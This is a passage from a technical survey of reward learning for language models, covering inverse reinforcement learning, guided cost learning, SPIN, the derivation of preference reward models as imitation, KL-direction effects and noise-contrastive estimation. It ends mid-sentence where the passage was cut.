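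The gradient is the average features of the demonstrations minus the average features under the model. Once these averages match, the model gets the same average reward as the expert under any reward that is linear in the features, even if the learned weights are wrong. This guarantee may not hold if the features omit something the expert cares about. For example, if drivers avoid a street because of its potholes and no feature records potholes, the model can match every average and still use that street.

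Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route on average. The fastest route shared 72.4%, and the most likely route from a model that assigns probabilities to one turn at a time shared 77.3%. The maximum-entropy model was only slightly better than the turn-by-turn model on this measure, but it gave the drivers' routes much higher probabilities. Its average log-probability was −6.85, against −7.91 for the turn-by-turn model, which makes the typical route nearly three times as probable.

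The same paper illustrates the difference with three equally good routes between two places. One route separates from the others at the first junction, and the other two separate later. The turn-by-turn model splits probability evenly at each junction, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. The maximum-entropy model normalises over whole routes and gives each a third.

Normalising over whole routes was computationally feasible because many routes pass through the same road segment. A recursive calculation can add up the possible continuations from that segment once and reuse the result. The same approach saves no computation for text, because the reward depends on the whole response and two responses that differ in their first word never reach a common state.

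### Guided cost learning

Without a recursion, the average over the model's own samples needs actual samples, and the energy-based policy is hard to sample from. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), trains a second model to supply them. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be this proposal distribution. Importance sampling gives

$$Z_\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r_\phi(x, y)/\beta)}{q(y \mid x)} \right].$$

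The algorithm alternates between two steps. It updates the reward, weighting each sample by the ratio in brackets, and then updates $q$ to bring it closer to the current energy-based policy, which makes the estimate more accurate.

The update of $q$ minimises the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$. By the identity behind the optimum of RLHF, this is the same as maximising expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Training the sampler is therefore the second stage of RLHF, except that the reward changes during training. Once the reward has been fitted, $q$ can also be used as a policy that imitates the expert.

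The weights become unreliable if $q$ misses trajectories with high rewards. Early on, $q is most likely to miss the demonstrations, because training raises their rewards before the policy can produce them. Guided cost learning therefore draws half its samples from the demonstrations and half from $q$, and uses $\frac{1}{2}\tilde{p} + \frac{1}{2}q$ as the denominator of the weights, where $\tilde{p}$ is a rough estimate of the demonstration density. If $\tilde{p}$ is the current model $\pi_\phi$, no weight can exceed $2Z_\phi(x)$. In the earlier example, 100 samples from the reference policy usually missed the one rare, high-reward response, but an expert who followed the energy-based policy would produce it in about nine out of ten demonstrations.

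### Adversarial training with the energy inside the discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains two models against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a sample is real rather than generated. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that GAN training with one change to the discriminator is the same algorithm as guided cost learning.

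If real and generated samples are equally common, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{demo}}/(p_{\text{demo}} + q)$. An ordinary GAN learns this ratio as a whole. When the generator's probability $q$ is computable, however, the discriminator only has to learn $p_{\text{demo}}$. Finn and colleagues insert the energy-based model for it:

$$D_\phi(x, y) = \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_\phi(y \mid x) + q(y \mid x)} = \sigma\!\left( \frac{r_\phi(x, y)}{\beta} - \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log Z(x) \right).$$

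This is an ordinary logistic classifier whose input is the reward minus a known correction, with $-\log Z$ as a trainable offset. It is optimal when $\pi_\phi = p_{\text{demo}}$ for any generator, whereas the optimum of a standard discriminator changes with the generator.

The equivalence has three parts. First, the value of $Z$ that minimises the classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning. Second, at that value, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to $\phi$ equals the gradient of the sampled maximum-likelihood objective. Third, the generator's loss is the average of $\log(1 - D_\phi) - \log D_\phi$ over its own samples. This average equals $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$, so training the generator is the same as training the sampler.

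These results hold under several conditions:

- The generator must provide exact probabilities, which image GANs usually do not but autoregressive language models do.
- The offset $Z$ must be at its best value for the current reward. With prompts, that means one value for each prompt.
- The importance weights must use the current model as the estimate of the demonstration density, and the gradient must treat these weights as constants.
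- The generator must minimise the particular loss above. Other common GAN losses lead to other divergences.

Finn and colleagues describe the estimate of $Z$ as unbiased, but this is exactly true only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations, because the sample includes real demonstrations while the weights use the model's density. The two distributions match at the optimum, so the method still has the right solution, but before then its gradient is approximate.

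### Imitation without recovering the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016, keeps the ordinary discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to make them harder to distinguish, with the goal of behaving like the expert. As Finn and colleagues point out, the cost function stays implicit in the discriminator and can't be recovered, and users discard the discriminator after training.

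In the three-response example, with a uniform generator and the correct rewards, the discriminator of Finn and colleagues outputs 0.63 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.30 for C. Once the generator has learned to match the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for all three, as GAIL's does. But the discriminator of Finn and colleagues still contains a separate reward function, with values of $\ln 4$, $\ln 2$ and 0, up to a constant, whereas GAIL's has only its output of 0.5, which no longer distinguishes a good response from a bad one.

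A recovered reward is useful for ranking new responses or training another policy, but it is unnecessary for imitation alone. GAIL also works when the policy's probabilities are unavailable, but in practice it has been hard to train stably on language models. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, could train T5 models with GAIL only from checkpoints that maximum likelihood had already brought close to the data, and found GAIL very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

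### Rewards from fine-tuning data

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, fit a reward to the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning. They fit it by maximum likelihood, with the policy defined as the optimum of the RLHF objective for that reward. The first of their two designs trains a separate reward model to score demonstrations higher and samples from the policy lower, then trains the policy with that reward model. In principle these steps alternate, but a single round was enough in their experiments, so all the samples came from the starting policy.

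The other design replaces the reward with the log-ratio reward and trains only the policy. The gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\big].$$

Li and colleagues see in this contrast the key reason why their methods can tell preferred responses from others. The average over the model's own samples is always zero, however:

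$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The remaining gradient is that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because the log-ratio reward normalises itself, lowering the score of generated responses has no further effect on average. With exact gradients and fresh samples, learning a reward in this form is therefore the same as imitating the demonstrations.

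Li and colleagues' practical algorithm differs from the exact gradient by applying a logistic loss to the difference between the two log-ratios and by reusing each batch of samples while the policy changes. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does both. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game in which the new model learns to distinguish the dataset's responses from those of its previous version $\pi_t$. The loss is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the chosen response, the model's own output as the rejected one and the previous version as the reference policy. After each round, the new model generates the next set of rejected responses. At the start of a round both log-ratio rewards are zero, so the first step points, on average, in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning. SPIN's updates differ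 from those of supervised fine-tuning only later, when $\pi_\theta$ has moved and the rejected responses still come from $\pi_t$.

Chen and colleagues prove that the demonstration distribution is a fixed point of SPIN: a model that matches it has nothing left to learn. They also show that minimising the loss exactly in one round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}.$$

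At $\beta = 1$, a single round would reach the demonstrations, while smaller values would overshoot. At $\beta = 0.5$, a response with half its proper relative probability would have twice the proper value after one round, return to half after the next, and keep alternating forever. Exact updates therefore converge only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. In practice, training stops well before the exact minimum, so the formula does not predict real runs well.

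SPIN started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on the UltraChat200k dialogues, and it reused 50,000 prompts from that dataset. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while two more epochs of supervised fine-tuning added less than one point. In one example, the starting model invented exact percentages for how people in Southampton commute, but after one round of SPIN it gave a general description instead. OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues, so the demonstrations came from stronger models, although the paper presents the method as needing no help from one.

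Li and colleagues measured smaller gains from the same starting model. In their evaluation, two rounds of SPIN raised its score from 59.48 to 61.02. Their own method, which generates new samples more often, reached 61.03 in its best setting and did worse than SPIN in three others. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average score was 37.27 after supervised fine-tuning and 37.69 with the best variant of their method. These results support training against the model's own samples, but not the claim that fresher samples help much. The two papers' scores for the starting model differ by more than a point, so their final scores are not comparable.

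In a test closer to reward learning, Li and colleagues trained only on the preferred responses from a preference dataset, then compared the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses to new prompts. Their two methods gave higher probability to the preferred responses, while supervised fine-tuning gave higher probability to the rejected ones.

### When a learned reward adds something over copying

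If neither the reward nor the policy is restricted, fitting a reward to demonstrations and copying them directly have the same solution. Any advantage of fitting a reward must therefore come from restricting the reward or the policy, from the way training approaches the solution, or from information that copying cannot use.

Finn and colleagues consider a policy too simple to represent the expert. Imitation minimises forward KL, which pushes the policy to cover everything the expert does, so it also produces implausible behaviour. Fitting a more flexible energy function to the expert first, then training the policy on it with reverse KL, avoids this but makes the policy's behaviour less varied. The argument fits a robot with a small controller better than a language model, whose reward model is often a copy of the same network as the policy.

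Errors also compound in robots trained by imitation. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a worse mistake. Training on the robot's own trajectories can teach it to recover. Wulfmeier and colleagues expected less benefit for text, because a model that writes one token at a time cannot take back a mistake. In their experiments, adding the model's own samples to training barely changed accuracy but made the outputs more diverse.

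Their main method needs no such samples. They rewrote an existing algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, as maximum likelihood plus a penalty. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token in the demonstration and $s'$ the text with that token added. The model gives each possible token a score $\ell(s, a)$, called a logit, and $v(s) = \log \sum_a \exp \ell(s, a)$. The loss for one token is

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \big( \ell(s, a) - \gamma\, v(s') \big)^2,$$

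where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$ discounts later tokens. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training ignores their overall level. The penalty uses that level to store a value for the text so far, and it links the value at each position to the value at the next. The difference inside the brackets is the implied reward for the token. At $\lambda = 0$ the loss is ordinary copying.

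This method slightly improved task performance and more clearly improved diversity in models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The gains were larger for small datasets and long outputs. On the smallest subsets of a summarisation dataset, ordinary fine-tuning overfitted and lost performance over time, while the penalised version did not. The method also added relatively little computation. An update of the largest T5 model took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031 for maximum likelihood, and generating samples would have added another 1,823.

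Wulfmeier and colleagues then tested whether the implied rewards tracked the quality of the model's outputs, using a version of their method that trained partly on the model's own samples. For summaries, the total reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of overlap between the generated and reference summaries. The correlation was 0.43 for a translation metric but only 0.17 for correctness on maths problems. Rewards derived in the same way from a model trained by maximum likelihood had correlations near zero.

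A limit on the reward can also keep the policy from copying the demonstrations too closely. In an example from Li and colleagues, a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy is uniform and the data contain only one of the responses. Copying the data gives that response all the probability. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, the fitted policy gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$, which is 58% at $R = \beta = 1$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 with the same $R$ raises this to 99.99%, and with no limit on the reward the response gets all the probability, as it does under copying.

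Copying has a different problem when the demonstrations are incomplete. Current models often write out their reasoning before an answer, but a dataset may contain only answers, which leaves no reasoning to copy. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to distinguish reference answers from generated ones, and uses its estimated probability that an answer is a reference as the only reward. The judge is not shown the reasoning, so the policy can use any reasoning that leads to convincing answers. On a task that combines arithmetic and code, supervised fine-tuning on the answers reached about 45%. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, training on the learned reward overtook training with an exact correctness check, but only after 4,000 steps, and the runs with the judge were longer than those with the exact check. Results were worse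 with a weaker judge.

The same paper describes a model trained to write abstracts for grant proposals from their titles. Scientists found its abstracts harder to distinguish from real ones than abstracts written by leading general-purpose models. This confirms that the model learned to imitate real abstracts, but does not measure the quality of the proposed research.

A classifier that separates an expert's work from a model's may rely on style, which is often the easiest difference to detect. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) therefore labelled model-written reasoning as positive if it reached the expert's answer, and expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors as negative. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% accuracy with the learned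 reward and 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning. The result was sensitive to the reward's design, falling to 38.4% when every token was scored instead of only the last one. The learned reward did better in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, with the best scoring scheme chosen separately for each combination. After training, using the reward to select among 16 generated solutions improved accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

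Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of external verifiers, but when a maths problem has a single correct answer, checking agreement with the expert's answer provides the same information as a verifier. Part of the advantage over copying may therefore come from giving the classifier labels for which of the model's own attempts succeeded. Preference pairs provide similar labels for tasks without a checkable answer. When both responses in a pair come from the same model, its general style does little to help the classifier distinguish them.

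## Reward modelling from preference pairs as imitation

Xiao and colleagues treat the chosen responses in a preference dataset as if they were expert demonstrations and fit a reward to them by maximum likelihood. With one approximation, this objective becomes the usual reward-model loss. They then show that training a language model on the resulting reward is the second stage of RLHF. The other steps are exact, so the claim that RLHF is a form of imitation depends mostly on this approximation.

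### From chosen responses to the Bradley-Terry loss

The derivation starts from the energy-based policy at $\beta = 1$, which is $\pi_\phi = \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r_\phi)/Z_\phi$. Imitating the chosen responses means minimising the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$, which is maximum likelihood. Apart from terms that don't depend on $\phi$, the loss is minus the reward plus $\log Z$:

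$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exact}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ -r_\phi(x, y_w) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\big(r_\phi(x, y)\big) \Big].$$

This loss doesn't use the rejected responses at all. It does contain the sum over every possible string.

To remove the sum, Xiao and colleagues replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside it with a distribution that gives probability 1/2 to $y_w$, 1/2 to $y_l$ and zero to everything else. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two rewards, the loss for one pair becomes

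$$-r_w + \log\left( \tfrac{1}{2} e^{r_w} + \tfrac{1}{2} e^{r_l} \right) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}\right) - \ln 2 = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \ln 2.$$

The constant $\ln 2$ has no effect on training, and the rest is the Bradley-Terry reward loss. The logistic function appears because only two candidates are left in the sum, so the derivation does not need the assumption that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

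The fitted energy-based policy still can't generate text efficiently, so the last step trains an ordinary language model $\pi_\theta$ to match it. Xiao and colleagues describe this as distillation. They minimise the reverse KL,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r_\phi/\beta)/Z_\phi \big),$$

where $\beta$ is back in the exponent and $Z_\phi$ now normalises the distribution at that temperature. The RLHF objective $J(\pi_\theta)$ equals $\beta \log Z_\phi$ minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so minimising the divergence is the second stage of RLHF.

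### Proposition 4.1 and its conditions

Xiao and colleagues combine the two fits in their Proposition 4.1. According to the proposition, KL-regularised RLHF with $\beta = 1$ amounts to the nested problem

$$\min_{\pi_\theta} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\phi^* = \arg\min_{\pi_\phi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi),$$

with $\pi_{\text{chosen}} = \pi_\phi = \pi_\theta$ as its equilibrium. The inner problem fits the reward and the outer one trains the policy. If both reach their optimum, the language model produces the chosen distribution.

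For the equilibrium to exist, the reference policy must give nonzero probability to every response in the chosen distribution. The reward model must also be able to express $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt, and the language model must be able to represent $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$. The proposition leaves these conditions implicit.

The condition $\beta = 1$ is explicit, and it is restrictive. The reward fit uses $\exp(r)$, while the distillation uses $\exp(r/\beta)$. With any other temperature the final policy is

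$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 20, so a response that is 10% more common among the chosen responses than in the reference policy's output has its weight multiplied by 6.7 instead of 1.1. The learned policy therefore differs from the reference policy in the same direction as the chosen responses do, but by much more.

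The inner problem uses the exact forward KL, which sums over all responses, whereas the reward stage of RLHF minimises the pairwise loss. The proposition therefore describes RLHF only if the two losses lead to the same reward.

### What the two-point distribution changes

A reference policy depends only on the prompt, but the two-point distribution depends on the training pair, so two labelled pairs for the same prompt would have different reference policies. Minimising the pairwise loss therefore does not maximise likelihood under any single distribution over responses. If we substitute the two-point distribution throughout the energy-based policy, not only in $Z$, the model for a pair gives the chosen response probability $e^{r_w}/(e^{r_w} + e^{r_l})$. Maximising this probability trains the model to classify which of two given responses the labeller chose.

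The step makes more sense as an estimate of $Z$. Xiao and colleagues note that both responses in a pair typically come from the reference policy. If they are independent samples, $\frac{1}{2}(e^{r_w} + e^{r_l})$ is the plain Monte Carlo estimate with $N = 2$, and it is unbiased because the sum is the same whichever sample is labelled "chosen". But the loss contains the logarithm of this estimate, which is on average lower than $\ln Z$. The pairwise loss minus $\ln 2$ is therefore, on average, a lower bound on the exact loss, and reducing it doesn't necessarily reduce the exact loss.

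The example with three responses shows how large the difference can be. The reference policy is uniform, the rewards are $\ln 4$, $\ln 2$ and 0, and labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model between two independent samples from the reference policy. When both samples are the same response, that response counts as chosen. A then wins often enough to make up 44% of the chosen responses, B makes up 33% and C 23%. The exact loss would reproduce these shares. The pairwise loss, with enough data, recovers the original rewards and so gives a different policy:

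| Policy at $\beta = 1$ | A | B | C | Forward KL from the chosen distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.033 |
| Reward from the exact loss | 44% | 33% | 23% | 0 |
| Reward from the pairwise loss | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0.043 |

The pairwise loss moves the policy past the distribution of chosen responses, and the policy ends up further from that distribution than the untrained reference policy is. This happens because each chosen response had to beat only one other sample, so even the best response can be at most twice as common among the chosen responses as in the reference policy's output. The pairwise loss has no such limit, since it gives a very high reward to a response that nearly always wins.

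Xiao and colleagues then propose a training method that uses only the rejected responses as a stand-in for the reference policy. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026), which builds on that method, explicitly assumes that rejected responses are samples from the reference policy. This assumption fails in the example. Both responses in every pair are sampled from the reference policy, but C makes up 44% of the rejected responses and only 33% of the policy's output.

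Xiao and colleagues' own experiments are also hard to explain as imitation of the chosen distribution. For summaries and dialogue, their reference policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. If that fine-tuning had matched the chosen distribution perfectly, the exact loss would already be at its minimum with every reward equal, leaving nothing to learn. Yet DPO, which uses the pairwise loss, produced a model that GPT-4 preferred to the reference policy in 71% of comparisons on summaries and 69% on dialogue. It also beat the chosen responses in 58% and 59% of comparisons, where a perfect imitator would win half the time. However, fine-tuning never matches a distribution perfectly, and GPT-4's judgments are not the same as the labellers'. Xiao and colleagues would also say that a policy can beat the chosen responses by imitating mainly the best of them.

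### The direction of the KL divergence

One rough explanation for why supervised fine-tuning does worse than RLHF, if both imitate the chosen responses, is that they minimise KL divergence in different directions. In theory the two have the same optimum, but reaching it requires full coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation. Without both, the direction affects which responses the model learns to favour. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, so it spreads probability over everything in the data and overestimates the long tail. RLHF minimises reverse KL, which concentrates probability on a subset of high-reward responses.

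*DRIFT* (2026) adds that forward and reverse KL agree to second order near the target, so the choice between them should matter most while the policy is still far from it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that reverse KL is better for imitating only some aspects of the demonstrations, though it requires the learner to generate its own answers.

Whether fine-tuning spreads probability in practice is less clear. A dataset often has a single chosen response for each prompt, and the forward KL from a single response is lowest when the model gives that response all the probability. *GIFT* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as driving the policy toward a highly peaked distribution around the demonstrations, which is the opposite of covering a long tail. Which happens presumably depends on how long training runs and how much the model generalises across prompts.

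RLHF could also concentrate probability because its target, the energy-based policy, is sharply peaked at a low temperature. A model that matched this policy by forward KL would be peaked too, so the direction of the KL divergence need not be the cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected reward, with the KL penalty only working against that loss. Separating the two explanations would require changing the direction while keeping the target fixed.

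*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares KL directions in the penalty that keeps each update close to the policy that generated the samples. Forward KL made training steadier but consistently gave lower final performance. This fits the general view of forward KL as the more conservative choice, but the penalty measures divergence from an earlier policy, not from the distribution of chosen responses.

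Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more directly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. The reward was 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning reached comparable or higher accuracy on most target tasks and lost much less accuracy on other tasks.

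Simulations with Gaussian distributions show that the direction of the KL divergence does not by itself determine how much a policy forgets. For a policy with a single peak, learning the new task by forward KL removed 0.64 of the overlap with the old one, and reverse KL removed 0.70. For a policy with two peaks, forward KL removed 0.12 and reverse KL left the old peak largely intact. In the language models, removing the KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models on instruction following. Training on the model's own recent responses reduced forgetting. Even models trained by supervised fine-tuning forgot much less when the current model generated new training data at the start of each epoch.

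*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) offers similar evidence. It compares supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on rewards from a 20-billion-parameter verifier, a model that checks responses. Reinforcement learning did better on every benchmark and, unlike fine-tuning, did not make the model worse at maths. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so its objective was not a reverse KL to any energy-based policy.

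Preference training can do worse than supervised fine-tuning. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning gave a Mistral model 28% accuracy on school maths problems and a Llama 3 model 46%, while DPO gave them 22% and 39%.

### When a detour through a reward model should not help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF should work better than offline methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. Both use the rejected responses, so access to them can't explain a difference. RLHF's reward model can only lose information from the pairs it trains on, and sampling from the policy creates no new human judgements.

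Under ideal conditions, training a reward model on preference pairs and then running reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the pairs offline. Suppose that the reward models can express exactly the same functions as the log-probabilities of the policies, that both stages find their exact optimum, and that an entropy bonus replaces the reference policy. The reward with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss is then the log-probability of the policy that the offline method would find. Reinforcement learning on this reward returns that same policy, because it has to match a distribution that the policy can already represent. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF and DPO with a reference policy, provided that the policies under consideration include the optimal ones. This argument concerns the likelihood of the labelled choices, whereas Xiao and colleagues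 start from the likelihood of the chosen responses.

To find out why practice differs, they trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, to summarise forum posts. The offline version ran DPO on about 93,000 preference pairs. The online version first trained a reward model on the same pairs, using the same fine-tuned model with one layer added. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings.

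The online version's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. Adding prompts that nearly tripled the online training set barely changed the win rate.
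- Reward models might make better use of varied data. Online training still improved the offline policy when all the pairs came from a single model, with GPT-4o as the labeller.
- Offline methods might fail to keep the policy close to the reference policy. The gap appeared even though both versions used the same regulariser, and in earlier work, adding an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO didn't close it completely.
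- Reward models might generalise better to new responses. They did, but they were also more accurate on held-out pairs of the kind they had trained on, which itself needs explaining.

They don't claim to have ruled any of these out completely.

### Judging as an easier problem than writing

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose each token with all the possible continuations in view. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the optimal logit for the next token $a$ after the text $s$ is

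$$\ell(s, a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s, a} \exp\big(r(x, y)\big),$$

up to a constant that all the tokens at that position share. This is the log of a partition function for the responses that begin in one particular way. A policy has to encode such a sum at every position, even if the reward itself is simple. DPO's log-ratio reward doesn't avoid the problem, because it is made of the policy's own probabilities.

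If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward stage finds a fairly simple reward, and reinforcement learning then computes the optimal policy for it. RLHF in effect searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline methods search all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF gives the maximum-likelihood policy within this smaller set if the reinforcement learning stage loses nothing. They argue that the same reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning, which fits the policy directly, as offline methods do.

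The accuracy results are consistent with this. A separate reward model predicted held-out preferences best, followed by a reward made of log-probabilities and then DPO's log-ratio reward. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size.

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where online training added only about one point to the win rate. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording a generated summary repeats in the same order. Online training then added nothing, although another epoch of offline DPO still helped slightly.

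Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations predict them too. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical result that offline methods need data covering the responses of every policy under consideration, while online methods need data covering only those of the optimal policy. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a preference dataset covers them better, and this too should shrink the gap between online and offline methods. With ROUGE-L, the score depends on a human summary that the reward model is not given. The reward model therefore cannot score summaries of a new post well, so online training would gain little whatever the cause of the usual gap.

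Two papers from 2026 suggest that the gap between judging and writing varies with the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the same size as the policy, gave no improvement over prompting it to judge, while training a 32-billion-parameter judge raised its accuracy by 10%. Swamy and colleagues had found no benefit from larger reward models, but mathematics may be harder to judge than summaries. *The Future of Facts* found that models verify facts better than they generate them only within a certain range of exposure to the data, and it cites other tasks on which models generate better than they verify.

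The effect of model size is also unclear. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models on pairwise judgements of their responses, and their win rate against the untrained model rises from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. *Aletheia* (2026) trains models to check code, and found that the advantage of an online method over DPO fell from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion. That advantage should grow with model size if larger models have a larger gap to exploit. The two results may not conflict, since *Rubric Curriculum RL* measures improvement over the untrained model, not over an offline method, and the models in *Aletheia* are trained as judges.

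## How sampled negatives change the learned reward

The reward learned from a pairwise loss depends on where the rejected responses come from and whether a labeller compared them with the chosen ones. Xiao and colleagues replace the sum in the partition function with one chosen and one rejected response, so the rejected response acts as a sample. Researchers had fitted other unnormalised models with such samples for years, and their results show how the samples affect the fitted reward.

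### Picking the true response out of a set

Ranking noise-contrastive estimation turns the fitting of a distribution into a multiple-choice test. For each prompt, we take one true response $y_0$ from the data and draw $M$ negatives $y_1, \dots, y_M$ from a proposal distribution $q(y \mid x)$ that is easy to sample from. The model gives each candidate a score $h(x, y)$, and the loss is the cross-entropy of picking the true one:

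$$\mathcal{L}_M = -\log \frac{\exp h(x, y_0)}{\sum_{i=0}^{M} \exp h(x, y_i)}.$$

The denominator has $M + 1$ terms, however many responses are possible.

Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analyse this loss for models with probabilities proportional to $\exp s(x, y)$. They set $h = s - \log q$, which corrects for the proposal producing some responses more often than others. The energy-based policy has $s = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$, so its score is

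$$h(x, y) = \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

If the negatives come from the reference policy, the correction is zero and $h = r/\beta$. With $M = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the loss is then $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_0) - r(x, y_1))$, the usual reward-model loss. Chen and colleagues get the DPO loss at any $\beta$ by using the log-ratio reward as the score without dividing it by $\beta$, so $h = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The rejected response in DPO then serves as a sample for estimating $Z$ as the average of $\exp h$ over the two responses.

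An average over two responses is a poor estimate of $Z$, and its logarithm is biased. But Ma and Collins prove that the ranking loss has the right optimum for any number of negatives, even one, provided the model can represent the true distribution. They contrast this with importance sampling, which uses the samples to compute a likelihood gradient estimate that is biased for any finite $M$. Chen and colleagues help explain the difference by showing that the gradient of the estimated $\log Z$ is correct on average if $y_0$ comes from the model's own distribution. At the optimum, the model's distribution matches the data's, so the bias disappears.

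The binary version of noise-contrastive estimation classifies each candidate separately as data or noise. It works only if $Z(x)$ is the same for every prompt or the score can account for the difference. In a small counterexample from Ma and Collins, two responses have true odds of 1 to 3, but the binary version estimates 3 to 7 even with unlimited data. The ranking version avoids this error because any term shared by all the candidates for a prompt cancels in the softmax.

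### Why the proposal enters the reward

Suppose we shuffle the $M + 1$ candidates and ask which one came from the chosen distribution. When the negatives are independent of the chosen response, Bayes' rule gives candidate $k$ the probability

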